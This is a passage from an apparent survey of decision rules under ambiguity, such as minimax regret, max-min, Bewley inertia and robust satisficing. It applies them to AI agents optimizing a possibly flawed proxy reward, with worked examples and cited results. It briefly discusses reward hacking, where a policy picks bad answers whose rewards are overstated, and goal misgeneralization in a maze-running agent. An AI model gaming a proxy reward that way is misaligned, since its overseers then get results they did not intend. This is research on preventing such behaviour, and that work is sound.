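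Researchers dispute whether minimax regret avoids this flaw. *Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler, 2015) discusses Giovanni Parmigiani's 1992 argument that the regret rule can also ignore extensive evidence. Montiel Olea and colleagues think the concern is more serious for max-min in realistic problems, and their results support this view.

### Many optimal rules

The regret-optimal rule depends on how the gap *g* compares with σ, the standard error of the nearest country's estimate. If *g* is below about 1.25σ (exactly √(π/2)σ), the optimal rule is unique and involves no randomization. That rule is to adopt the policy if a weighted sum of the estimates is positive, with more weight on nearer countries. Above that threshold, there are infinitely many optimal rules.

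With σ = 3.9, the switch comes at a gap of 4.9, far below 18.75. Montiel Olea and colleagues compare two optimal rules for this case. Under the *linear* rule, the share of the population that gets the policy rises in a straight line from 0 per cent at an estimate of −18.75 to 100 per cent at 18.75. Under an older *smooth* rule, the share follows a normal curve and never reaches 0 or 100 per cent.

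| Estimate from nearest country | Share under linear rule | Share under smooth rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 77% | 76% |
| 20 | 100% | 92% |

Both rules have a largest expected regret of about 9.4, which is half the gap. Any weighted average of the two has the same largest expected regret, so there are infinitely many optimal rules. Adopting whenever the estimate is positive has a largest regret of about 12.5.

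With a gap this wide, an optimal rule must sometimes randomize if it uses only the nearest country's estimate and never makes adoption less likely when that estimate is better. A government could avoid an open lottery by letting the estimate's last decimal places decide, but those digits would then serve as the random draw.

Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend the linear rule because it randomizes over the narrowest range of estimates of any symmetric, steadily rising optimal rule. It also does better away from the worst case. If the true effect in the nearest country is 20, the largest expected regret is about 1.0 under the linear rule and 3.5 under the smooth one. Designers who check only that a rule is minimax-regret optimal could therefore pick a needlessly poor one.

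Oddly, neither rule uses the estimate from the second country in the case, which is slightly farther away at 7.9 units but has a more precise estimate, with a standard error of 2.4. If the two effects were known to be exactly 10 and −5, including the second country would cut the top of the range at home from 28.75 to 14.75, and balancing the regrets would give the policy to 63 per cent of the population instead of 77. The rules do not use this information because they minimize regret at the worst possible combination of effects, which need not resemble the observed results. A team with several imperfect proxies would probably want a rule that uses all of them.

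The exact solutions also require a symmetric problem, meaning that if a pattern of effects is possible, so is its mirror image. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) identifies this assumption as the basis of recent progress on exact rules. A proxy that can overstate but never understate breaks the symmetry, so the formulas don't apply to the four-option example, though we can still balance regrets there.

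### When hedging becomes necessary

Montiel Olea and colleagues apply the linear rule to a researcher who estimates a policy's effect but suspects that an unmeasured factor has biased the estimate by up to *g* in either direction. The usual *breakdown point* is the smallest bias that could reverse the sign, which is simply the size of the estimate. They propose another: the largest *g* at which minimax regret still supports adopting the policy without hedging. For a positive estimate *b*, rearranging their formula gives

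$$g=\frac{b}{1-2\,\Phi(-b/\sigma)}$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With a standard error of 1:

| Estimate | Bias that could reverse the sign | Bias at which hedging begins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.10 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.01 |

A team has a new program that beats the old one by 1 point on a proxy. If the proxy could be off by 1.4 points, the team should switch completely, even though the new program might actually be worse. If the proxy could be off by 2 points, the team would run the new program on 77 per cent of the machines under the linear rule.

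Noise allows this extra tolerance because expected regret averages over all the estimates that might have come up. In the most dangerous states, the estimate is about as likely to be positive as negative, so a plain cut-off rule already behaves somewhat like a coin toss. An awkward consequence is that more precise data can turn full adoption into partial adoption. If the team runs a longer evaluation that halves the standard error and again finds a gain of 1, hedging begins at a bias of 1.05 instead of 1.46.

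### Options that nobody takes

Suppose an engineer adds a fifth rewrite, E, to the four-option example. It has a proxy score of 9, and engineers choose it once in a thousand times (taking that probability from A), so its hidden cost could be as high as 400. An agent that must commit to one option would never take it, because its regret could reach 401. Yet E reverses the choice between the others:

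| Option | Largest regret without E | Largest regret with E |
|---|---|---|
| C | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| D | 4 | 7 |

If the whole cost falls on D, the best available option is now E at 9 instead of C at 6, so the regret from choosing D rises from 4 to 7. The agent switches from D to C. If it can randomize, the probability that it chooses D falls from 62.5 to 34 per cent, and it chooses E only 0.4 per cent of the time. Max-min still ranks C above D, since an option's worst value doesn't depend on the other options.

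According to the cemmap slides, the statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that minimax regret violates *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that an unchosen option shouldn't affect the choice among the rest. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses such violations to identify which ambiguity a person perceives.

The economist Charles Manski defends rules whose choices depend on the menu. He argues that an agent wants to choose well from the options it actually has, and that consistency with choices from hypothetical menus does not improve its welfare. On this view, any rule that respects dominance is rational. The argument is persuasive for a menu that designers write once, but respecting dominance is a weak standard, and in the countries problem weak dominance rules out nothing.

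The defence is harder to accept when somebody can benefit from changing the list of options. An engineer who prefers C could propose E, knowing nobody would run it. An agent that generates its own candidate plans could influence the choice in the same way, even by accident. Before calculating any regrets, designers who use the rule should at least remove options they would refuse to run.

Decisions made in sequence raise a related difficulty. If E was available yesterday but has since been withdrawn, an agent that still counts E when calculating regret chooses C, while one that ignores it chooses D. Halpern and Leung (2015) point out that the theory doesn't settle whether to count forgone options. They find that counting them explains some common patterns of behaviour, and they characterize when it guarantees a form of consistency over time.

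A regret bound also applies only to the options used to compute it. Adding E raises the largest regret of the 62.5/37.5 mixture from 2.5 to 5.5. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) estimates each stakeholder's utilities instead of using minimax regret over a fixed set of policies, because an accurate estimate remains useful when the feasible policies change.

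### Regret over possible rewards

Researchers in reward learning have used the rule for well over a decade. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* applies it to sequential decisions with a partly known reward function. The calculation also yields a *witness*, the reward function under which the chosen policy has the most regret, which helps decide what to ask the designers next. The four-option mixture has two witnesses, a flaw in C and a flaw in D. Ruling out a flaw in C would lower the largest regret only from 2.5 to 2, while ruling out a flaw in D would lower it to zero, so a team that hopes to rule out a flaw should inspect D first. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives a set of candidate rewards from expert demonstrations and trains a policy to minimize its worst regret over that set.

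*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) applies minimax regret to language models. It considers all reward errors whose total absolute size, across all possible answers to a prompt, stays within a limit. With a limit of 8 in the four-option example, max-min chooses C and D with equal probability, while minimax regret chooses D 75 per cent of the time. As the limit grows, minimax regret lowers a score threshold and gives probability to more options. Each option above the threshold, except the top one, gets probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds the threshold, and the top option gets the rest.

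This error set has no trusted distribution, so when the limit on errors is very large, the rule approaches an even spread over every possible answer. For a language model, most of those answers would be gibberish. In addition, the worst error can always be one that understates the reward of an answer the policy neglects. When a policy spreads its choices over many answers, the rule therefore guards mainly against missing good ones, while designers worried about reward hacking fear that the policy will choose bad answers whose rewards are overstated.

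Wang and colleagues prove that their rule earns at least as much true reward as max-min if the proxy ranks all answers correctly. But in that case, taking the top-scoring answer does at least as well as either rule, so the theorem is little help in choosing a rule for a proxy that may misrank answers.

Their experiment is more informative. They trained a language model with half a billion parameters on one reward model and judged it with a larger one. The best improvement that each method reached during training, averaged over five runs, was:

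| Method | Peak improvement |
|---|---|
| Max-min | 0.79 |
| Minimax regret, basic version | 1.17 |
| Standard training (PPO) | 1.20 |
| Standard training (GRPO) | 1.27 |
| Minimax regret, full version | 1.43 |

The full version spreads its correction over several sampled answers and allows for more error as the model drifts from its starting point. Both regret versions clearly beat max-min, but the basic one didn't beat standard training, so the refinements matter as much as the criterion. Wang and colleagues also used the larger reward model to set the initial error limit and tune other settings, so a team with no better way to judge answers than its proxy would have to guess these values.

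*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) takes the maximum regret over situations instead of rewards. In one of its tasks, a simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner of the maze during training. The mouse may learn to run to the corner instead. To counter this, an adversary keeps selecting the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score. A max-min adversary could settle on mazes where no policy can score well and the mouse has little to learn. An adversary that maximizes regret has little reason to select such mazes, because regret in them is small.

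A policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum is provably also within ε of the best possible result after any shift in the mix of mazes. Ordinary training has no such guarantee if mazes with the cheese away from its usual place are rare enough. In the experiment, ordinary training needed about 10 per cent of mazes to be of this kind, while all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1 per cent. The agents received the correct reward even in these rare mazes, so the method helps when evidence about a known objective is sparse but would not correct a faulty reward.

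Minimizing regret also requires a good estimate of the best achievable score. When given the exact score, the most flexible adversary worked in all three tasks, even when only one training maze in 100,000 was revealing. In a harder task with keys and chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the same adversary estimate the score from past attempts, and the resulting agents did worse than those from ordinary training.

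## Keeping a default or meeting a target

Designers can measure a policy against something they know, such as the engineers' current practice or a target set at the lowest result they would accept. Minimax regret instead measures it against the best available option, which nobody can identify while the flaw is unknown. Designers can use current practice as the baseline without ranking every pair of policies, or use a target without knowing how large the error is.

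### Leaving the default only for a sure improvement

Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper that first circulated in 1986, gives up completeness, the axiom that a chooser can rank any two acts. The chooser then has a set $\mathcal{P}$ of probability distributions and prefers one act to another only if all of them agree:

$$f\succ g\quad\text{if and only if}\quad\int u(f)\,dP>\int u(g)\,dP\ \text{ for every }P\in\mathcal{P}$$

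Many pairs of acts remain unranked. Bewley therefore adds an *inertia assumption* that the chooser has a status quo and leaves it only for an alternative they prefer. Bewley says inertia is consistent with rationality but not required by it.

In the urn with between 40 and 60 red balls, a max-min player who owned the bet on red would sell it for 9 dollars. Bewley's player would sell it only for more than 12 dollars, the most it can be worth on average, and buy it only for less than 8, the least it can be worth on average. At 9 dollars, Bewley's player would therefore keep the bet if they owned it and would not buy it otherwise.

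For a faulty proxy, the natural default is to go on imitating γ. A policy replaces it only if it is worth more under every error in the error set. The worst error for any other policy uses up the whole limit *k*, which also lowers γ's value by exactly *k*. The policy's smallest advantage over γ is therefore its guaranteed value minus γ's:

$$\Big(\sum_i\pi_i s_i-k\max_i\frac{\pi_i}{\gamma_i}\Big)-(2-k)$$

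| Policy | Smallest advantage, *k* = 0.4 | *k* = 0.6 | *k* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | −0.93 | −1.40 | −1.87 |
| C | 1.73 | 0.60 | −0.53 |
| D | 0.40 | −3.40 | −7.20 |
| C 75%, D 25% | 3.40 | 2.60 | 1.80 |

At *k* = 0.4, C and D both beat the default under every error. They can't be ranked, because D is worth 4 less than C if the whole cost falls on D and 6.67 more if it falls on C. At *k* = 0.6, only C beats the default under every error.

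When no option qualifies, the agent keeps the default with certainty. Taking C half the time and imitating γ otherwise doesn't help, because it halves C's advantage in every state, and a negative advantage stays negative. An agent limited to single options would therefore stay with γ at *k* = 0.8. The 75/25 mixture would still qualify, since C and D fail in different states, but the agent can choose it only if it is listed as an option.

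### What inertia leaves open

With *k* = 0.4, the error set includes the objective under which C and D are both worth 5 and no policy can earn more. So no policy beats any mixture of C and D under every error, while all these mixtures beat γ. Bewley's theory therefore permits any of these mixtures, including C or D for certain.

An engineer who controls the order of proposals can control the result, because any option the agent accepts becomes its new status quo. An agent that hears about D first adopts it and keeps it when C is offered later, with a guarantee of 2. If it hears about C first, it ends up with a guarantee of 3.33.

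Bewley's strictest version of inertia applies only to options that arrive by surprise, because ignoring a foreseeable option can make a plan worse. For example, a borrower might plan a loan without considering that someone may later offer insurance against a low income. However small the chance of that offer, a slightly different plan would have been better under every probability the borrower considers. An agent that knows it will generate more candidates should likewise look at them before settling on one.

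The indecisive agent switches only when the new option is better under every objective in the error set, so a series of switches can't leave it worse off than where it started. Nobody can lead it round a circle of options, charging a little for each exchange. The max-min rule doesn't protect a team that already runs C in this way. It would move the team to the 75/25 mixture, which is worth 1 point less than C if the whole loss falls on D. Bewley similarly observes that people who follow max-min are keen to buy insurance, while inertia discourages buying it.

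All this depends on the default. At *k* = 0.45, D is acceptable if the default is A but not if it is γ or C. The best practical argument for γ as the default is that it is the only way of acting for which the designers have evidence about the average error. If the work changes so that the evidence no longer applies, they would be keeping γ only out of habit. Where data leave unlimited room for doubt, inertia keeps the status quo indefinitely, as max-min did for the government that had only foreign evidence.

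### Allowing a limited loss

Savochkin (2014), in *Mistake Aversion and a Theory of Robust Decision Making*, keeps the comparison with a default but always reaches a decision. The chooser has a leading probability distribution *P*₀ and a set of alternatives that might be right instead. Among the available acts, the chooser maximizes expected utility under *P*₀, subject to

$$\int u(f)\,dP\ \ge\ \tau(P)\int u(d)\,dP\quad\text{for every }P$$

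Here *d* is the default, and τ(*P*), between 0 and 1, is the share of the default's value that the act must achieve if *P* is right. The default always meets this requirement, so the agent has at least one permitted act.

Suppose *k* = 0.5, the list contains γ, C and D, and the leading guess is that the proxy is exact. Savochkin measures utility from the worst possible outcome, which here is −1, the value of A if the whole error falls on it. On that scale, D can be worth as little as 1 in a state where imitating γ is worth 2.5, or 40 per cent of the value of imitating γ. A team that requires 90 per cent discards D and chooses C, while a team that accepts 40 per cent keeps D and chooses it.

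The share can be lower for less plausible distributions. In one of Savochkin's examples, it falls gradually from 1 at the leading distribution to zero at a chosen distance from it, so more remote errors count for less.

The dependence on the worst outcome is a weakness when the reward is a proxy. If the designers discovered that some other outcome could be worth −10, they would have to measure value from −10, and D would look safer because its worst case would rise from 40 to 87 per cent of the default's value. The leading guess can also undo some of the caution. If that guess is that the proxy is exact, the agent maximizes the proxy among the options that pass the screen, so it takes the most aggressive of them.

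### Fixing the target instead of the error

Designers may know what result they need without knowing how wrong the proxy could be. *Robust satisficing* fixes a target *r* and picks the policy that can tolerate the largest error in the proxy and still meet that target. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for accepting a result that is good enough. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose robust satisficing as a standard of rational choice for cases where trying to maximize utility may be self-deceptive.

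With a limit on the average hidden cost, a policy meets the target under every permitted error if its guaranteed value, as derived for the max-min rule, is at least *r*. Write *R* for the policy's largest ratio π*ᵢ*/γ*ᵢ*. The largest error budget it can tolerate is then

$$k=\sum_i\frac{\pi_i}{R}\,(s_i-r)\ \le\ \sum_i\gamma_i\,\max(s_i-r,\,0)$$

The inequality holds because π*ᵢ*/*R* can't exceed γ*ᵢ*. The agent reaches the upper limit by giving every option that scores above *r* the full ratio *R* and every option below *r* a ratio of zero, which makes it a quantilizer whose cut-off is the target.

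| Target *r* | Options admitted | Policy | Largest tolerable *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | D | D 100% | 0.15 |
| 5 | C, D | C 75%, D 25% | 0.4 |
| 3 | C, D | C 75%, D 25% | 0.8 |
| 1 | B, C, D | B 60%, C 30%, D 10% | 1.5 |

The calculation uses the form of the error but not its size, so the designers must believe that the proxy never understates the true reward and that the average hidden cost under γ is the right measure of error. If they instead measured error by the largest hidden cost on any single option, D would tolerate the most error at every target, and the agent would maximize the proxy.

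Ben-Haim and Demertzis (2015), in *Decision making in times of uncertainty*, stress that a higher target always leaves less room for error, and that a target equal to the predicted result leaves none. In the example, a target of 10 fails as soon as D has any hidden cost. They also show that changing the target can reverse preferences. They describe a bank comparing two loan portfolios. One has mostly low-risk borrowers whose chances of default the bank has estimated roughly, and the other has mostly high-risk borrowers whom it has studied more carefully. The first is more robust if the bank needs a present value of 0.7, and the second if it needs only 0.6.

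An agent that must commit to a single option faces a similar reversal, choosing more boldly as its target rises. Option *i* tolerates a budget of γ*ᵢ*(*sᵢ* − *r*), so D is more robust than C for targets above 4, and C is more robust for targets below 4, until the target is low enough that A or B becomes the more robust choice.

### A different kind of target

Long, Sim and Zhou (2022) developed a version in which the target is what the agent should achieve if the prediction is right. The agent then minimizes *fragility*, the rate at which the result may fall as the prediction gets worse. For hidden costs, this means finding the smallest α for which

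$$V(\pi,c)\ \ge\ r-\alpha\sum_i\gamma_i c_i\quad\text{for all }c\ge 0$$

The smallest possible α is the policy's largest ratio π*ᵢ*/γ*ᵢ*, and the average proxy score must be at least *r*. For *r* = 3, the agent chooses A 25 per cent, B 45 per cent, C 22.5 per cent and D 7.5 per cent of the time, with a fragility of 1.5. At *k* = 0.4, that policy guarantees only 2.4, while the 75/25 mixture that the other version selects for the same target guarantees 5. This formula ensures 3 only if the proxy is exact, so it is unsuitable for a designer who never wants less than 3.

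The fragility version can also have no solution. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) gives the example of locating a hub when customers' frustration grows with the square of their distance from it. If customers could be arbitrarily far away, no fixed rate of decline can bound the losses.

### Where the target comes from

Kurtz and van Parys call the target arbitrary, and it plays much the same role as *k* does in max-min. Defenders reply that people often know what they require better than they know the extent of their ignorance. Ben-Haim (2010) mentions break-even rewards and legal minimums. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) suggests that someone tuning a machine-learning model could use the accuracy of the best known model, such as 97 per cent, as a guide. These are good answers when a real threshold exists,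 but a team that merely wants its program to be fast has no obvious value of *r* to choose.

A target can also be too easy. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) notes that fragility drops to zero once some decision meets the target under every possible error. Suppose an inspection shows that no option has a hidden cost above 4. D is then always worth at least 6 and C never more than 6, but both meet a target of 2 under every possible error, so the rule ranks them equally. For such cases, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, suggest treating robust satisficing as a necessary condition, then choosing among the options that satisfy it on other grounds, for instance by ruling out dominated ones.

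They also give a reason to use a threshold at all. Some rules count the plausible probability distributions under which each option is best. Suppose a climate policy that combines a tax with a subsidy is best under 60 per cent of them, and a tax alone is best under the other 40 per cent. If somebody adds a second combined policy and the 60 per cent split evenly between the two, the tax alone wins with 40 per cent. Counting the distributions under which each option is good enough avoids this, provided that whenever one combined policy is best, the other is good enough. A program that generates dozens of near-identical rewrites could easily cause such a split.

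Saying that an option succeeds in "more" cases requires some way to weigh the cases, and Mogensen and Thorstad worry that these weights are really probabilities. They think this objection may be answerable when the cases are probability distributions, since perhaps no single distribution is correct, but harder to escape when the cases are states of the world. The error-budget version doesn't count cases, but it still needs a measure of each error's size.

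Kurtz and van Parys would have the designers set an upper limit on *k* instead of a target. For each error size, they compare a policy's guarantee with the best guarantee available to someone who knew that size, and they choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. If *k* could be anywhere from 0 to 1, the agent chooses C 60 per cent of the time and D 40 per cent, and its guarantee is never more than 2.4 below the best.

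### Max-min under another name?

Sniedovich (2011), in *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis*, proves that the robustness calculation in Ben-Haim's *info-gap* theory, the best-known form of robust satisficing, is a max-min problem. In the proof, the agent chooses an error budget along with a policy. For a given error, the value of that choice is the budget if the policy meets the target, and minus infinity if it doesn't. The agent maximizes the lowest value across all errors within the budget.

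Ben-Haim accepts that, with a suitable error size, either rule can be made to choose what the other chooses, but he denies that they always lead to the same decision. The four options illustrate both points. The policy for *r* = 3 is also the max-min policy for *k* = 0.8. But suppose the designers believe that *k* is 0.4, need a value of 5, and must commit to one option. Max-min picks C, which guarantees 3.33. Robust satisficing picks D, because D meets the target up to *k* = 0.25 and C only up to 0.15, even though D guarantees only 2 at *k* = 0.4. Kurtz and van Parys prove that, when the problem is suitably convex, the fragility version also has a solution that is max-min for some error size. For example, the policy above with a fragility of 1.5 is max-min optimal at *k* = 2, where it ties with imitation.

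So the mathematics is the same, but in practice the designers must supply a different number. If they choose *r* = 3 and *k* turns out to be 1.2, the 75/25 mixture guarantees only 1, while a max-min agent given the correct *k* would have guaranteed 1.6.

Another objection is that the calculation starts from a best guess. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* argues that this makes the robustness model inherently local, so it can't deal with severe uncertainty. Ben-Haim answers that the sets of possible errors expand, usually without limit, and that the theory measures how wrong the best guess can be without assuming that it is right. But the score still depends only on the smallest error that could cause failure. With a target of 5, D tolerates an error budget of only 0.25 because the whole error could fall on D. D would still meet the target with any amount of error on A, B or C, but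 the score doesn't reflect that.

Ben-Haim points to *proxy theorems*, which show that under particular conditions a more robust choice is also more likely to succeed. For a proxy reward, the size of the smallest error that would make a choice fail helps indicate its chance of success if small errors are more likely than large ones. Designers have reason to doubt that small errors are more likely here, because a search has already selected D for its high score.

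## Checking a rule for problems of scale, time and missing possibilities

Before adopting a decision rule, designers can test it by changing the units of one candidate objective, letting the agent learn something partway through its plan, or supposing that the true objective isn't on their list. A rule can fail any of these tests even if its arithmetic is sound.

### Changing the units of one objective

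In the four-option example, every possible objective is the proxy score minus a penalty in the same units. Candidate objectives collected from different people may not have this form. Suppose two engineers each write a reward function for the four rewrites. The first thinks the flaw is in C, and values C at 3.33 and D at 10. The second thinks the flaw is in D, and values C at 6 and D at 2. Both rank A and B below C, so the choice is between C and D.

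Then one engineer starts reporting values in tenths of a point, which makes every number in that objective ten times as large. The table shows how often each rule chooses D instead of C:

| Rule | Same units | "Flaw in D" times ten | "Flaw in C" times ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, equal odds | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Max-min | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| Smooth model, equal odds, *a* = 1 | 30% | 100% | 0% |
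| Minimax regret | 62.5% | 14% | 94% |

Under max-min, the second engineer loses all influence by switching to tenths. The second engineer's objective now gives D 20 points, while the first engineer's never gives any option more than 10, so the first objective is always the worst case and the agent maximizes it alone. Under minimax regret, the same switch increases the second engineer's influence. The regret from choosing a flawed D rises from 4 to 40, so the agent nearly always chooses C. An engineer who wanted to sway the result could inflate the numbers under the regret rule and shrink them under max-min.

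When the second engineer uses tenths, an agent following the smooth model chooses C for certain, as an expected-value agent would, if *a* is below about 0.03, and D for certain if *a* is above about 0.18.

In a separate test, if the second engineer adds 10 to every value, regret doesn't change, but max-min and the smooth model at *a* = 1 both switch to choosing D with certainty. Minimax regret therefore needs the objectives to share a unit, while the other two also need them to share a zero.

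### Putting objectives on one scale

One remedy is to give every objective the same mean and variance under the trusted distribution γ, as the correlation-based error sets do. Both engineers' objectives average 1.6 under γ, with standard deviations of 2.30 and 2.06. Whatever units the engineers used, after rescaling max-min chooses D 29 per cent of the time and minimax regret chooses it 60 per cent of the time.

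This remedy discards information about how large a rare harm is. If an objective gives every option a value of zero except one that causes a loss, the size of that loss after rescaling depends only on how often engineers choose the option. If they choose it once in a million times, the loss becomes 1,000 standard deviations, whether the option slows a program slightly or shuts down a power grid.

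Designers could instead set each objective's worst option to 0 and its best to 1. Regret is then one minus value, so max-min and minimax regret give the same answer, which is to choose D half the time. But adding one terrible option to the list would change the scale.

The unit used to compare possibilities can also be the wrong one, even when they all share it. *Knightian uncertainty*, an essay named after another term for ambiguity, describes a player who faces one of two boxes without knowing which, and must choose between a gamble and a sure payment. In the first box, the gamble has a 99 per cent chance of losing 1,000 dollars and a 1 per cent chance of winning 99,300. It is worth 3 dollars on average, and the sure payment is 2 dollars. In the second box, a similar gamble is worth 5 dollars on average, and the sure payment is 10.

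A max-min player who counts in dollars takes the gamble, since it is worth at least 3 dollars on average and the sure payment might be only 2. The rule protects the player against the unknown box but not against the known 99 per cent chance of a large loss. The essay concludes that the utilities should express caution. I think that is right for large losses, and that designers who dread a collapse should give it a very low value in every objective before they apply any rule. But this doesn't settle what they should do when the probabilities are unknown.

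Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, propose a rule that doesn't depend on the units of utility. It applies to a person who knows the odds of a lottery but is unsure which utility function to apply to money. For each candidate function, the person works out the lottery's *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount that would be equally good, and values the lottery at the lowest of these amounts. Someone who thinks an even chance of 10,000 dollars or nothing is worth between 3,500 and 4,500 dollars would pay at most 3,500. Multiplying a utility function by ten doesn't change any certainty equivalent, because it multiplies the utility of both the lottery and the sure amount by ten.

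To borrow the idea, designers need something that has value under every candidate objective, such as hours of engineers' time. For each objective, they would work out how many saved hours are as good as a given policy. If one hour is worth 1 point to the first engineer and 10 points to the second, whose points are a tenth the size, the conversion cancels the change of units and max-min returns to choosing D 25 per cent of the time. The designers must get the exchange rates right, since a tenfold mistake in one would do the same damage as in the table. An objective under which saved hours have no value has no exchange rate.

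### Information an agent would rather not have

Certainty equivalents can also make people depart from their own plans. In one example from Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, a person with two candidate utility functions prefers a sure 3,000 dollars to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but prefers a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. Suppose they face the first choice only if they win an earlier lottery, which has a 25 per cent chance. Before the lottery, they plan to gamble on the 4,000, but if they win, they take the sure 3,000 instead.

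Ambiguity causes similar reversals, and an agent that foresees them may refuse free information. Suppose a bent coin lands heads with a probability between 40 and 60 per cent. One bet costs 50 cents and pays 1.10 dollars on heads, and another offers the same terms on tails. A max-min player refuses either bet alone, because each could lose 6 cents on average. Now suppose the toss of a fair coin determines which bet the player is offered. A player who must accept or refuse before the toss accepts, because the average gain is 5 cents whatever the bent coin's probability. A player who sees the result of the toss first refuses either bet and gains nothing, so by the max-min standard it is better to choose without seeing it.

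For the same reason, an agent with the 75/25 mixture of C and D would give up to 1.67 points to avoid seeing its own draw before acting.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, consider such behaviour absurd enough to discredit ambiguity aversion as a form of rationality. Their urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. A 10-dollar bet on "red or yellow" is worth 6.67 dollars on average whatever the mix, while a bet on "black or yellow" may be worth as little as 3.33 dollars. A max-min player therefore chooses "red or yellow".

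Suppose the player then learns that the ball isn't yellow and can change the bet. If they update every possible mix by Bayes' rule, the probability of black is now between one third and one. A bet on black is worth at least 3.33 dollars and a bet on red may be worth nothing, so the player switches to black. Someone who foresees the switch would pay up to 3.33 dollars to avoid the news.

A player who doesn't foresee this switch can do even worse. Suppose they can bet on "black or yellow" for free, or pay a small fee to choose between that bet and "red or yellow" after hearing whether the ball is yellow. They pay the fee because they plan to bet on "red or yellow". If the ball isn't yellow, they switch to black, so they end up with "black or yellow" minus the fee, which is worse than the free bet in every case.

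### Commitment and its price

A player who could commit to the original plan would avoid both problems, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that commitment has an odd consequence. Suppose yellow at first pays nothing, and the player can spend 3 dollars to make it pay 10. If the ball isn't yellow, the player then bets on black or red. A player who spends the 3 dollars plans to bet on red, because "red or yellow" guarantees 3.67 dollars after the cost. A player who doesn't spend it plans to bet on black. Once they learn that the ball isn't yellow, both players have the same information and the same remaining bets, but they choose differently because one of them has already spent 3 dollars and can't get it back.

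To make red look best at that point, the first player has to discard every mix with fewer than 20 red balls. Hanany and Klibanoff proposed rules that adjust beliefs in this way. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that two people with the same evidence then hold different beliefs.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that no theory can fully allow every attitude to ambiguity, keep the agent's plans optimal as news arrives, and make each choice depend only on what may still happen. On this account, the player who avoids the news is trading the value of the information against the value of being able to keep to a plan, and isn't averse to information. If the player could fully commit to a plan, information could never hurt, because they could commit to ignoring it.

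Siniscalchi changes the urn example to separate the two values. Without news, the player can bet only on "black or yellow", which guarantees 3.33 dollars, or on red, which guarantees nothing. With news, the player could plan to bet on yellow if the ball is yellow and on red otherwise, which guarantees 6.67 dollars. The information is therefore worth 3.33 dollars to a player who can commit to this plan, but a player who can't commit gains nothing from it because they will switch to black.

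Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this need for commitment strange. They argue that a smoker who throws away cigarettes is guarding against a craving, whereas people can change a way of reasoning once they see its faults. Siniscalchi answers that the theory should describe people who have already thought their preferences over. This dispute matters less for an artificial agent, since its designers choose both the rule and how firmly the agent sticks to a plan. The designers can calculate the whole plan beforehand if they can list everything the agent might learn. An agent that instead applies the rule afresh after each observation could abandon its earlier plan.

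In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2002) keep max-min plans consistent over time by requiring the set of probability distributions to be *rectangular*. A rectangular set contains every combination of one member's probabilities for the next piece of news with other members' probabilities for what follows. They prove that max-min preferences at every stage are consistent over time if and only if the set is rectangular and the chooser updates each member by Bayes' rule.

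This requirement causes problems in the 120-ball urn. The smallest rectangular set lets the probability of yellow range from 0 to two thirds and, separately, the probability of black among the other balls range from one third to one. The player no longer switches, but only because they now prefer "black or yellow" from the start. The enlarged set also allows any probability of black from one ninth to one, although the player knows that exactly a third of the balls are black. Epstein and Schneider report the same reversal in a similar urn and accept that consistency may be a problem in such settings. They recommend rectangular sets where people naturally describe uncertainty one step at a time. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that a theory of rational choice should cover whatever information people receive.

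The max-min agent in the four-option example passes this test. If the agent knows which hidden costs are possible but nothing about their odds, its set of distributions is rectangular for any news about those costs. After an inspection, the agent can always keep its old mixture, whose guarantee can't fall when the inspection rules out some of the possible costs, so it has no reason to refuse an inspection. Problems arise when designers add partial knowledge of the odds, as in the urn, or let the agent see its draw before acting. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) derives a condition similar to rectangularity for the smooth model.

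### A quantilizer that acts many times

A quantilizer's guarantee can also weaken over time, even if the agent never changes its mind. Suppose the agent chooses rewrites for two programs that run together, drawing separately from the 75/25 mixture for each. If each program has its own hidden cost averaging at most 0.4 under γ, the agent is guaranteed 10 points for the pair.

But suppose the designers know only that the engineers' pairs have an average total cost of at most 0.8. The flaw may appear only when both programs get the aggressive rewrite, perhaps because each removes a check that the other relies on. Engineers who choose independently pick D twice one time in 400, so this pair could have a hidden cost of 320. The agent picks D twice one time in 16, so its expected cost could be 20. Its average proxy score is 14, so the guarantee is −6.

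With each further draw, the agent can overuse the worst combination by another factor of 5. After ten decisions, it can choose that combination almost ten million times as often as engineers do.

The designers can restore the bound by having the agent rank whole plans and draw once. Drawing from the top 21 per cent of the engineers' pairs guarantees about 6.4, the most that can be guaranteed under this limit. The gain shrinks as plans get longer. Over 100 programs, the top fifth of the engineers' complete plans scores only about 0.4 points more per program than their average plan, whereas separate draws from the top fifth would score 5 points more. Designers who want the larger gain need evidence that losses add up across decisions instead of appearing in rare combinations.

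### When the truth is not on the list
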